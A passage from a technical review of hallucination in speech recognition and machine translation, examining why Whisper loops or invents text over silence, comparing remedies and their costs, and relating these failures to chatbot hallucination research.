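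Condensed audio plausibly makes it harder for the decoder to track its position in the audio. If one vector covers several words and some of those words are missing, the decoder has less information about what it has already transcribed. The two Granite models share an encoder and both looped often, which suggests that the size of the language model matters less than the audio it receives.

However, two results from the same comparison fit the hypothesis badly. Whisper has no such bottleneck and gives its decoder 50 vectors per second of sound, yet Whisper-small looped more than any other model. And on the unaltered recordings of Indian accents, loops made up 111 of the larger Granite model's 158 insertions but none of the smaller one's 42, although the compression was the same. (A single recording could have produced all 111.)

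Compression is a reasonable guess so far, but with three levels of compression and different training data at each level, the pattern could also have arisen by chance or from another difference between the models. A proper test would be to train several versions of one recogniser with the same encoder, language model and data, changing only the number of vectors per second that reach the language model. If the hypothesis is right, masking the same recordings should produce more loops as that number falls.

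### Changing one part of the decoder

Comparing whole models leaves many possible causes. Glazer and colleagues instead changed individual parts of Whisper-large-v3 while it was transcribing. They had seen it loop on repetitive speech, speakers who switched languages, and fragmentary or very noisy audio. For example, when a speaker said "hey" ten times, Whisper wrote it hundreds of times.

They used two methods. In patching, they run the model on a reference recording and save the numbers that one component produces. Then they run it on the recording that causes the loop and put the saved numbers in place of the component's own:

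$$\tilde{a} = (1 - \alpha)\, a_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{ref}}$$

Here a_orig is the component's normal output, a_ref is the saved output, and α sets the strength of the change. With α = 1, the saved output completely replaces the normal output. The rest of the network runs as usual, so if the loop disappears, that component's output was helping to produce it. Ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, which tests whether the loop can occur without it.

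The researchers collected 102 Japanese and English recordings that tended to cause loops. They tried these changes on three components in each of the decoder's 32 layers. Self-attention draws on the text written so far, cross-attention draws on the encoder's vectors, and the feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

Only changes to cross-attention had a measurable effect. Patching it in layer 23 resolved 76% of the cases, and patching it in layer 18 resolved another 13%. The model has 640 cross-attention heads, 20 in each layer. Targeting one of them, head 13 in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1%.

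This is the most direct evidence about the cause of Whisper's loops, because the recording and the rest of the model stayed the same. It shows that the decoder's use of the audio affects looping and that a small change can interrupt a loop. It doesn't show that head 13 is defective, since most of the same loops could also be stopped at layer 23. The researchers also appear to have found the head and measured its effect on the same 102 recordings, which tends to make the best of 640 candidates look better than it would on new recordings. A transcript that stops looping can still be wrong.

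Glazer and colleagues suggest that cross-attention triggers a loop and self-attention keeps it going. In a looping transcript, they saw the output of layer 18's cross-attention start large and then shrink, as if the decoder were using the audio less and less, while self-attention stayed high. They think changing self-attention didn't help because the loop had already begun.

That explanation has a gap, because if they removed a layer's self-attention from the first token onwards, the change came before the loop. Perhaps instead many layers can copy earlier text, and removing self-attention from one leaves enough others to continue the loop. Removing it from several layers at once would test this.

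### Encoder or decoder?

Wang and colleagues found that self-attention had a large effect on a different failure, in which Whisper-large-v3 writes text for the short street sounds. They switched off self-attention heads in the decoder, numbered from 0 to 19, alone or in groups. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together cut the share of sounds with any text from 99.97% to 24.10%. Whisper could still transcribe speech, though its word error rate on clean audiobooks rose from 2.12% to 3.57%.

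The researchers attribute over 75% of the hallucinations to "3 of the 20 heads". But each of the 32 layers has 20 heads, and they seem to have switched off the same three in every layer, which makes 96 heads out of 640. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together also left more hallucinations than switching off head 1 alone, so it is hard to say how much each head contributes.

Aparin and colleagues looked for the problem in the encoder. For each encoder layer, they averaged the vectors over a non-speech recording and trained a simple classifier to predict from that average whether Whisper would hallucinate. A classifier's score was the probability that it ranked a recording that causes a hallucination above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. For Whisper-large-v3, the mean score across layers was 0.77 on new recordings, and the last layers did best. Changing the encoder's vectors also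 reduced hallucinations. They conclude that hallucination is not only a decoder problem.

These findings can both be true. Whisper's decoder receives the sound only through the encoder. If the decoder writes text for one recording and nothing for another, with the same settings and context, the encoder's vectors must differ in some way that matters. The new result is that a simple classifier can partly detect this difference. Successful changes to the encoder and to the decoder don't conflict either, because changing one part can prevent invented text even if the fault lies in the other.

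The decoder also seems to receive information that a recording contains no speech. Glazer and colleagues trained classifiers on the decoder's internal numbers, using 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, most of which Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. In layers 10 to 28, the classifiers told the two apart without error. If they did so by detecting differences in the sound, Whisper has enough information to leave the transcript empty but writes text anyway. However, the researchers took the numbers from the last token, after Whisper had written its transcript. The classifiers could therefore have detected the invented text instead, because it included phrases such as "thanks for watching" that few people in the speech recordings would have said.

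Expectations about likely words affect the encoder as well as the decoder, so the usual division, in which the encoder handles sound and the decoder handles language, is too simple. Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic recordings in which an unlikely word sounded like a likelier one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 of them. Patching encoder components with their output for white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of those 153 cases, and patching decoder components restored it in 126. However, the researchers tried many components, which raises the chance that at least one would work.

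Another of their experiments shows how the encoder and decoder can produce a hallucination together. They skipped the top layers of Whisper's encoder and passed the unfinished vectors to the decoder, for 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Vectors from early layers mostly led to empty output or punctuation. From about layer 20, Whisper sometimes wrote a fluent sentence that began correctly but then stopped matching the speech. One speaker said "Yes, I need repose" and went on to talk about an agitated day, but Whisper wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Between layers 27 and 30, loops appeared in around 60% of the recordings. Only the last two layers gave normal transcripts.

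The decoder was the same throughout, so the quality of the encoder's vectors determined whether it transcribed the speech, invented text or looped. Vectors from partly processed speech were more dangerous than vectors with almost no usable information. The decoder had never received such vectors in training, so the experiment shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in normal use.

The researchers repeated the test with Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper-large-v3's encoder to a language model. For 390 of the 400 recordings, in all three languages, it wrote "Kids are talking by the door" for at least one of the layers. The sentence probably comes from a collection of acted speech for emotion research. With the same encoder but a different decoder and training data, poor vectors led to a different memorised sentence.

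## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Developers can reduce Whisper's hallucinations by cleaning up the recording or the transcript, or by changing the model itself. Either approach can remove real speech from the transcript along with text invented during silence. To judge a remedy, developers therefore need to measure how much real speech is lost as well as the hallucination rate.

### Removing silence before transcription

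WhisperX, a widely used add-on, first runs a voice activity detector and gives Whisper only the parts of a recording that the detector marks as speech. If the detector is right, the decoder never receives a silent window.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared WhisperX with other remedies on three collections of non-speech sounds. With OpenAI's software, Whisper large-v3 left text for an average of 47.2% of the clips. With WhisperX, the figure was 5.2%. WhisperX also did better on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. Its word error rate was 2.67% on the clearer recordings, compared with 4.06% for OpenAI's software, and it rejected none of the speech. (The lower error rate may come from the way WhisperX divides recordings rather than from the removal of silence.)

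Audiobooks are an easy test for a detector, because the readers speak clearly and there is little noise. In a meeting, a detector may miss someone who speaks quietly at the far end of the table, and Whisper then can't transcribe what they said. Detectors also mistake noise for speech. According to Wang and colleagues, a popular detector called Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, so up to about 40% of similar noises could still reach Whisper.

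### Checks on the finished text

OpenAI's software checks the text of each window after the decoder has written it. The documentation on Mintlify, a site that hosts software manuals, gives these default thresholds:

| Check | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | Above 2.4 | Decode the window again at a higher temperature |
| Average log-probability | Below −1.0 | Decode the window again at a higher temperature |
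| No-speech probability | Above 0.6, with an average log-probability below −1.0 | Treat the window as silent |

The software starts at a temperature of 0, which is greedy decoding. If the text fails a check, the software retries at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in turn, and stops when a text passes.

The compression ratio is a test for loops. Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* gives the formula:

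$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{characters in the text}}{\text{bytes after compression}}$$

The compression program, zlib, replaces a repeated sequence with a short reference to the earlier copy, so looping text shrinks far more than normal text. For example, OpenAI's *Create transcription* shows the sentence "The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer day." It has 49 characters and compresses to about 54 bytes, because zlib finds little to shorten and adds a few bytes of its own. The ratio is about 0.9, so the sentence passes. (OpenAI's page prints a ratio of 1.24 with this sentence, but the formula doesn't give that result for such a short text.)

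The phrase "the 1st day of" comes from one of Whisper's real loops. Repeated 20 times, it has 299 characters but compresses to about 28 bytes. The ratio is about 11, so the software rejects the text and tries again. It would also reject a text of only five copies, which has a ratio of about 2.8, but would accept four, at about 2.3.

Normal speech in the same window can keep a loop from being detected. If a window has 300 characters of real speech that compress to 200 bytes, followed by ten copies of the phrase, the copies add 150 characters but only about 15 bytes. The ratio is then 450/215, or 2.1, and the loop stays in the transcript. The formula is also less sensitive in some languages. It divides characters by bytes, and a Japanese character takes three bytes before compression, so a Japanese loop has a lower ratio than an English one with the same number of characters.

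OpenAI's sample sentence has an average log-probability of −0.29, or an average token probability of 0.75, while the threshold of −1.0 corresponds to 0.37. This check can catch garbled text, but it detects loops poorly because each repetition tends to make the next one more probable. Stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching" also pass it, and they are too short to fail the compression check.

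Retrying also takes more computation, because the software may have to decode a window six times. The GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR Model Parameters* found that Whisper's transcripts varied substantially from run to run. It quotes Whisper's creators as saying that the last retries are less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct. In the model card for Whisper's first release, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that beam search and temperature changes reduce repetition only to some degree.

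Users can also stop the software from passing the previous window's transcript to the decoder. This may prevent a loop from spreading, but it makes names and style less consistent. Another setting, off by default, skips long silences when the software detects a possible hallucination. It requires a timestamp for each word, which adds about 20–30% to the processing time.

Lowering the no-speech threshold reduced hallucinations only slightly in Whisper large-v3. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed it from 0.6 to 0.5, the average hallucination rate fell from 47.2% to 46.0%. The rate fell more in the medium-sized version of Whisper, from 29.5% to 13.1%, when the threshold was lowered from 0.6 to 0.4, but the share of spoken recordings it rejected rose from 0.14% to 0.80%.

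None of these checks changes the model, so they disappear if a company runs Whisper with other software. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, has none of the three thresholds and no setting for the previous text.

### Lists of stock phrases

Whisper often invents the same phrases, so software can search the transcript for a list of them and delete any it finds. Barański and colleagues proposed such a list, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala made their own from Whisper's output for ESC-50. Their list reduced the hallucination rate from 44.3% to 38.8% on new ESC-50 clips, but only from 76.1% to 75.4% on the street sounds of UrbanSound8K.

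A longer list catches more. Zolkepli merged four public collections into a list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On 4,421 real recordings without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list, as did 72.1% of the faster turbo version's. But about 18–22% of the outputs for recordings with speech also matched. People do say "okay" and "thank you", and a match doesn't show whether the phrase was actually spoken. Deleting matches is much safer when a voice activity detector has already found no speech, but in that case it is simpler to delete all the output.

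### Changing the network's numbers during transcription

Two methods from 2026 change Whisper's internal computations without retraining it. Both studies are preprints and may not have been peer reviewed.

Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder's output using a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, that converts each encoder vector into a longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero. For large-v3, it turns 1,280 numbers into 10,240 features, with only 50 nonzero at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one property of the sound, whereas a single number in the original vector may reflect many.

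A simple classifier then finds the features that best predict whether a non-speech recording will cause a hallucination. The researchers shift those features and convert the result back into an encoder vector:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(s \odot \bar{z})$$

Here z lists the feature values and z̄ lists their averages. The entries of s are −1 for features that predict a hallucination, +1 for those that predict no hallucination, and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and α sets the strength of the change. If a feature that predicts hallucination has a value of 0.5 and an average of 0.1, an α of 3.5 lowers it to 0.5 − 3.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

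Changing 25 features in the small model and 10 in large-v3 was enough to reduce hallucinations considerably on 26,963 non-speech clips:

| Model | Non-speech clips with a hallucination | Word error rate, clear English audiobooks | Character error rate, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unchanged | 72.63% | 3.50% | 21.96% |
| Small, steered | 14.11% | 4.45% | 79.01% |
| Large-v3, unchanged | 86.88% | 2.11% | 9.29% |
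| Large-v3, steered in one layer | 29.03% | 2.38% | 42.87% |
| Large-v3, steered in two layers | 27.33% | 3.70% | 59.92% |

For large-v3, steering a second layer removed few additional hallucinations but added far more errors in English. Neither version is usable for Chinese. Aparin and colleagues attribute part of the damage in Chinese to the autoencoder, which was not trained on Chinese speech. Even without steering, passing the vectors through it roughly doubled large-v3's error rate in Chinese, averaged over the layers. An autoencoder trained on more languages might help, but nobody has shown this yet.

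Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder instead, in a study from September 2026. They collected decoder vectors for non-speech clips that caused hallucinations and for clips that Whisper correctly left blank. They subtracted one group from the other in pairs and calculated the few directions in which the two groups differed most. During transcription, their method removes the part of a decoder vector that points in those directions:

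$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^\top)B$$

The vector h comes from one decoder layer, and the rows of B are the directions to remove. Suppose h has only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the method removes the second number's direction. With α = 1 the result is 3 and 0, and with α = 0.5 it is 3 and 2. In large-v3, the method removes 4 of 1,280 directions.

This raises the no-speech probability above 0.6 for many noises, so the software discards the text, but it also discards some speech. When the researchers applied the method to every recording, large-v3 rejected 10.5% of the clearer audiobook recordings and 11.5% of the harder ones. They therefore had Whisper transcribe each recording normally first, and repeated the process with the change only if the first no-speech probability was at least 0.05. This lowered the rejection rates to 2.9% for the clearer recordings and 1.4% for the harder ones.

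With the gate, the hallucination rate of large-v3 fell from 76.1% to 2.7% on UrbanSound8K and averaged 4.1% over the three collections, slightly better than WhisperX's 5.2%. But the word error rate on clear audiobooks was 6.2% instead of 2.7%. On these figures, the voice activity detector is the better choice for anyone who can add one. The unchanged small and large-v3 models have exactly the same hallucination rate on the third collection, 21.35%, which may be a copying mistake.

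### Retraining on recordings without speech

A more permanent remedy is to train Whisper further on recordings whose correct transcript is empty. Wang and colleagues did this in 2025 with 105 hours of noise and music. When they retrained the whole decoder, the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on speech rose to 100%, which made the model useless for transcription.

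They then retrained only the three attention heads per decoder layer that they had linked to hallucinations, and called the result Calm-Whisper. Five passes through the data reduced the hallucination rate from 99.97% to 15.51% and the number of inventions longer than five tokens from 742 to 91. The word error rate rose only from 2.12% to 2.19% on clear audiobooks and from 4.07% to 4.13% on harder ones.

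This is the best trade-off among the studies that change Whisper itself, but the test covered only English speech and didn't measure whether the model could still transcribe a stock phrase that someone actually said. The result can't be compared directly with the projection method's 2.7% on the same sounds because the two studies counted hallucinations differently.

### Teaching Whisper both answers

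Zolkepli's September 2026 preprint, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that training on non-speech alone teaches a model to write less, not to recognise silence. Its main example is a version of Whisper that the company Mesolitica adapted for Malaysian languages, using training data that included non-speech audio. Of the five models compared, this one wrote words for the smallest share of silent clips (16.7%) and of other non-speech sounds (9.3%). But it returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase. It also transcribed only 41.1% of spoken stock phrases correctly, compared with 68.0% for the turbo model Mesolitica started from.

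Zolkepli's remedy is to train on recordings that trigger an invented phrase and also on recordings in which that phrase is spoken. For example, a recording of music gets an empty transcript, even though Whisper tends to write "thank you for watching" for it, while a recording of a synthetic voice saying "thank you for watching" gets those words as its transcript. The model then has to use the sound to tell the two apart.

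For the spoken examples, Zolkepli started with the list of 40,891 phrases and used only those that had occurred at least twice, since most of the others were meaningless fragments. Speech software produced clips of these phrases in several voices, and a recogniser checked that each phrase was audible. This produced 29,112 clips in 83 languages, with 22,845 for training and 6,267 for testing.

Zolkepli then trained 33 pairs of models from large-v3. Both models in each pair learned from 36,183 clips of noise, music, silence, speech and exact repetitions, and one also learned from the spoken phrases. The pairs differed in how much of the network the training changed and how fast. Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words on real voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the transcription of spoken phrases in 32.

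The best model had these results:

| Test | Original large-v3 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Silent clips with words | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Real voice-free recordings with words | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken stock phrases transcribed | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

In the first row, the number of silent clips with invented words fell from 26 to 1, out of only 42. The second row is more informative because it covers 4,421 real recordings, and the retrained model still wrote words for nearly half of them. Errors across the 58 languages also increased in all 66 models, but errors on English audiobooks hardly changed in most of them, so testing only English would have missed most of the increase.

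Without the spoken phrases, the models did much worse. One wrote words for only 7.1% of the voice-free recordings, the lowest rate, but it transcribed just 29.2% of the spoken phrases, and its error rate on audiobooks tripled to 11.3%. Most of the others still wrote words for over 90% of the voice-free recordings.

The pairs test well whether the added clips help, but they don't show why. Adding the clips also cut the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%. If the models improved because they had more speech of any kind, 22,845 clips of ordinary conversation should work as well as the stock phrases. Training a third group of models on such clips would test this. Some of the improvement from 69.8% to 82.7% may also come from the models adapting to synthetic voices, since the same speech software produced both the test phrases and the training phrases.

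The 58% figure is also weaker evidence against non-speech training than it seems. None of Zolkepli's own 66 models, including those without the spoken phrases, deleted more than 0.6% of the clips with repeated speech. Something else about the Malaysian model, such as its other training data or the turbo model's small decoder, may have caused the deletions.

The study also seems to conflict with Calm-Whisper about which part of the network to retrain. Zolkepli found that after changing only the attention components, the model still produced words on 76–91% of voice-free recordings, and that the feed-forward components had to change too. Calm-Whisper changed only attention heads and reduced hallucinations by over 80%. The two studies used different sounds and training data, so determining whether their results really conflict would require testing both approaches on the same data.

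### Models trained on Whisper's transcripts

Fixing Whisper could matter for other models too, because developers run it on recordings that have no transcripts and train new models on the output. Zolkepli gives as examples Distil-Whisper, which is smaller and faster than Whisper, and Kotoba-Whisper, a Japanese model. Nvidia also used Whisper transcripts to build Granary, a collection in 25 languages, and then trained its Canary and Parakeet models on it.

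These developers filter out transcripts that look wrong. That improves the training data, but Zolkepli argues that it also removes the examples that could teach the new model when to write nothing. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over music, for example, the filter discards both the music and the text, when it could have kept the music with an empty transcript. The new model then learns from Whisper's good transcripts but gets almost no practice with silence.

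Raunak and colleagues measured this kind of inheritance in translation, where retranslating the training data increased the number of suspected hallucinations. For speech, it has been argued for but not demonstrated. Zolkepli didn't test any of the models trained on Whisper's transcripts, and some evidence suggests that such models don't simply inherit its hallucinations. Wang and colleagues note that the study introducing Distil-Whisper found it less prone to hallucinations on long recordings than Whisper itself. Nvidia also added non-speech audio to Canary's training data, which gave the model examples of silence.

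### Detecting a bad translation

Developers can address hallucinations in a translation system by looking for signs that a translation is unreliable and replacing it. They can't avoid hallucinations by skipping silence, because nearly every sentence the system receives needs a translation.

One sign of a hallucination is low confidence, usually measured by the average log-probability, as in Whisper's checks. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* found that this simple score worked better than more complicated detectors that also needed no reference translation. Wang and Sennrich had found that unrelated sentences are improbable mainly in their first few tokens, but those tokens can be enough to lower the average. Suppose a 20-token hallucination has four tokens with a probability of 0.1 and 16 with a probability of 0.6. Its score is −0.87, compared with −0.51 for a translation in which every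 token has a probability of 0.6. In a 60-token sentence with the same bad start, the score would be −0.63, so the low confidence is harder to detect in long sentences. Loops can escape this test for the same reason as in Whisper.

How a translation depends on its source can also indicate a hallucination. Dale and colleagues proposed in 2022 to flag translations to which the source contributed little. Xu and colleagues did not find a low total contribution in hallucinations, and instead built a detector that flags translations relying on the same few source tokens throughout the sentence. It did better than a classifier based on estimates of translation quality. It also worked better on unfamiliar types of text than detectors built on large language models, which had no access to the translation model's internal numbers. However, only someone who runs the translation model can use it, because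 online translation services don't give users those numbers.

When a detector flags a translation, a second system can translate the sentence again. Guerreiro and colleagues found that a larger model from the same family often failed on the same sentences, while a model with a different design and different training data worked better. This fits the evidence that hallucinations come partly from the training data, since models trained on the same faulty sentence pairs will tend to share weaknesses.

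Because hallucinations are rare, most flagged translations will be fine. Suppose 1,000 out of a million translations are hallucinations, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the good translations. It flags 900 hallucinations and 9,990 good translations, so only about 8% of its warnings are correct. A person checking every warning would waste a lot of time on good translations. If a second system retranslates the flagged sentences instead, it only has to translate about 1.1% of the total, and a false alarm does little harm if the second translation is also good.

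### Penalising repetition

The most direct way to stop a loop is to make the decoder less likely to repeat tokens. A version of Whisper's transcription code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, has a repetition penalty that lowers the score of every token already in the output. The usual method is to divide these tokens' positive scores by the penalty before converting all scores to probabilities.

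Suppose someone says "I'm very, very tired". After the first "very", the decoder gives a second "very" a score of 5.0 and "tired" a score of 4.2. If these are the only candidates, their probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, and the decoder correctly writes "very" again. A repetition penalty of 1.3 lowers the score of "very" to 3.85 and its probability to 0.41, so the decoder writes "I'm very tired".

The same penalty may be too weak for a real loop. If the next word of the loop has a score of 12 and the best alternative has 5, dividing 12 by 1.3 still leaves 9.2, and the loop continues. The penalty can therefore delete a repetition that the speaker made and still allow one that the model invented, because it depends only on the output. A larger penalty would stop more loops, but it would also lower the scores of names and of common words such as "the", which any long transcript has to repeat.

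Some software bans repeated sequences outright. A rule that no three-token sequence may appear twice would stop every loop, but it would also spoil a transcript of Churchill's 1940 speech, which repeats "we shall fight" several times.

Unlikelihood training tries to teach the model not to repeat itself. Normal training only raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving a high probability to tokens that have already appeared:

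$$L_t = -\log p(y_t) - \lambda \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - p(c)\right)$$

L_t is the loss that training is meant to reduce at step t, y_t is the correct next token, and C_t contains the earlier tokens except y_t. All the probabilities depend on the preceding text. With λ = 1, an earlier token with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30. The correction is therefore much larger when the model assigns a high probability to repeating a token.

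Leaving the correct token out of C_t protects repetitions in the training text, but only at the step where they occur. At all other steps, training lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. A recogniser trained this way may need clearer audio to write a word the second time than the first. Another version penalises any token sequence that recurs in text the model generates during training. This can directly penalise correct output, since the speaker may have repeated the sequence.

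Text-only models have no source that determines how often a phrase should occur, so they can avoid repetition more freely. A remedy for transcription or translation has to be tested on real repetitions in the source as well as on loops. Zolkepli planned to compare 34 decoding settings for Whisper, including repetition penalties, but had not run the comparison when the preprint appeared.

### Comparing the remedies

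The starting rates below differ because the studies used different recordings and counting rules. Only the gains in the four rows that start at 47.2% are comparable with each other, because those rows come from the same study.

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice activity detector (WhisperX) | Text over non-speech | 47.2% to 5.2% | A separate program, which may miss quiet speech |
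| Lower no-speech threshold (0.5) | Text over non-speech | 47.2% to 46.0% | Almost none |
| Short phrase list | Stock phrases | 47.2% to 44.1% | Can delete phrases that people really said |
| Projection with a gate | Text over non-speech | 47.2% to 4.1% | Word error rate on clear audiobooks up from 4.1% to 6.2%; 2.9% of those recordings rejected |
| Steering of large-v3 in two layers | Text over non-speech | 86.9% to 27.3% | Chinese character error rate up from 9.3% to 59.9% |
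| Retraining three heads per layer (Calm-Whisper) | Text over non-speech | 99.97% to 15.5% | Word error rate up by less than 0.1 points in English; other languages untested |
| Retraining with noise and spoken phrases | Text over non-speech | 99.9% to 47.8% | Average character error rate in 58 languages up from 30.5% to 39.8% |
| Compression check and retries | Loops | No separate figure | Up to six decodings per window; later ones are less likely to be correct |
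| Repetition penalty | Loops | No figure for Whisper | Can delete real repetitions |
| Detector and second translation system | Unrelated translations and some loops | Depends on both systems | A second model, and repeated work on many good translations |

A developer who wants to use Whisper today has good reason to start with a voice activity detector, which removed most of the invented text in the only direct comparison and requires no change to the model. But it doesn't prevent inventions in the middle of speech, and OpenAI's compression check is still needed for loops.

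### Keeping the recording

Every remedy in the table misses some invented text or deletes some real speech. Because invented sentences look like real ones and deletions leave no trace in the transcript, readers can only find these errors by listening to the recording.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest that software should keep uncertain passages and mark them for a second transcription or a human check, instead of discarding them. A false alarm then does much less harm, because the doctor loses a few seconds instead of a patient's sentence. If the software marked 5% of an hour-long recording, someone would have to listen to three minutes of audio.

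Keeping recordings also makes it possible to check old transcripts with better models. Koenecke and colleagues needed the interview recordings to show that Whisper had invented sentences and that a later version no longer invented most of them. Old translations are easier to check because the source text takes up little space and people usually keep it.

Keeping audio of a medical visit creates a privacy risk, because the recording contains the patient's voice and often more private detail than the written note. A clinic therefore needs consent, secure storage and a date for deleting the recording. Keeping only the marked passages would reduce this risk, but if the detector missed an invented sentence, nobody could check it against the recording.

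## What do these failures share with chatbot hallucinations?

People can check a translation or transcript against its source, but they have to check a chatbot's answer to an open question against facts about the world. Researchers call agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with the facts "factuality", and an output can have one without the other.

If a French article says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an English translation that repeats the error is faithful but not factual. Changing Sydney to Canberra would make the translation factual, but it would no longer be faithful to the article.

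Chatbots can contradict the prompt, and they can also invent facts that the prompt doesn't contain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the prompt shows that there is one. They also asked it for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The birthday question has no source to check the answer against, but the failure looks similar to those in translation and speech-to-text, because the model gave a specific, fluent answer with nothing to base it on.

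### Fluent text from weak evidence

Whisper can write a stock phrase over silence because its decoder has to choose some token and the phrase is common. A language model also has to choose a token when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Sentences like this usually end with a sport, so naming one is a reasonable prediction even if the model doesn't recognize the name.

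When the researchers asked the same thing as a chat question, the model's output was an apology saying it had no record of him. To find out why, they built a replacement model in which parts of the network were swapped for features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features led to the answer, then changed those features in the original model to test the explanation.

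The researchers found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in chats. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. Batkin's name doesn't activate the "known entity" features. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model said Batkin played a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

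The same mechanism can fail by itself. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had also found internal signals for known and unknown names, and used them to make a model refuse familiar questions or invent facts about unfamiliar people. But Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Activating the unknown-name features also wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit they describe is only part of the mechanism.

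Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten smaller models on three sets of questions. Some questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. Before a model wrote anything, the researchers compared its scores for possible first tokens:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

Here z_t(x) is the score of token t for question x. A contains the tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and C contains all the others. A positive Δ means that the best answering token scores higher than the best abstaining one. In one example Δ was 3.25, which makes the answering token e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable. When Whisper processes silence, its first step involves the same kind of comparison, between "Thank" and the end token.

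Δ was higher for the answerable question in about 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question. The models therefore carry some information about which questions they can't answer. Yet they favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with model averages from 11% to 41%. Parts of the network that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, and parts that promote abstaining acted later, often too weakly.

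Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control rather than knowledge, which is too strong a claim for every case. The 81% is an average over many pairs of questions, so it doesn't show that there was a usable signal each time a model answered wrongly. The experiment does avoid a weakness of the similar finding for Whisper, where researchers took measurements after the model had written its transcript.

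### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain hallucination in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection. They show that a well-trained model will produce falsehoods at this stage even if every statement in the collection is true.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| members. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test is a mixture, half drawn from the true training text and half picked at random from E. If the classifier is wrong at a rate err_iiv (for "Is It Valid"), the model's own rate of false statements, err, satisfies

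$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the true text. Normal pretraining tends to make it small.

The classifier's two possible mistakes explain the formula. If the classifier accepts 10% of the false statements, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces falsehoods at least 10% of the time. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability must have gone to other rejected statements, and most of those are false.

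Suppose a model has never seen someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistakes are on the half of the test where the date is correct, so err_iiv is 0.5. Since it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost the same as the model's actual rate of 364/365.

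To estimate how often a model meets such gaps, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a correction for limited data. For N training examples, the correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million. The result applies only to facts without a pattern, so it doesn't predict errors in spelling or grammar.

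In translation and transcription, by contrast, bad training pairs are a leading suspected cause. Training on correct captions might stop Whisper from writing subtitle credits over music, but training on only true statements would not stop a model from inventing birthdays missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues' argument also doesn't depend on generating one token at a time, so autoregressive decoding can't fully explain what the failures have in common.

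In the second stage, after pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods. But most of the tests they use to judge it give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined worked this way.

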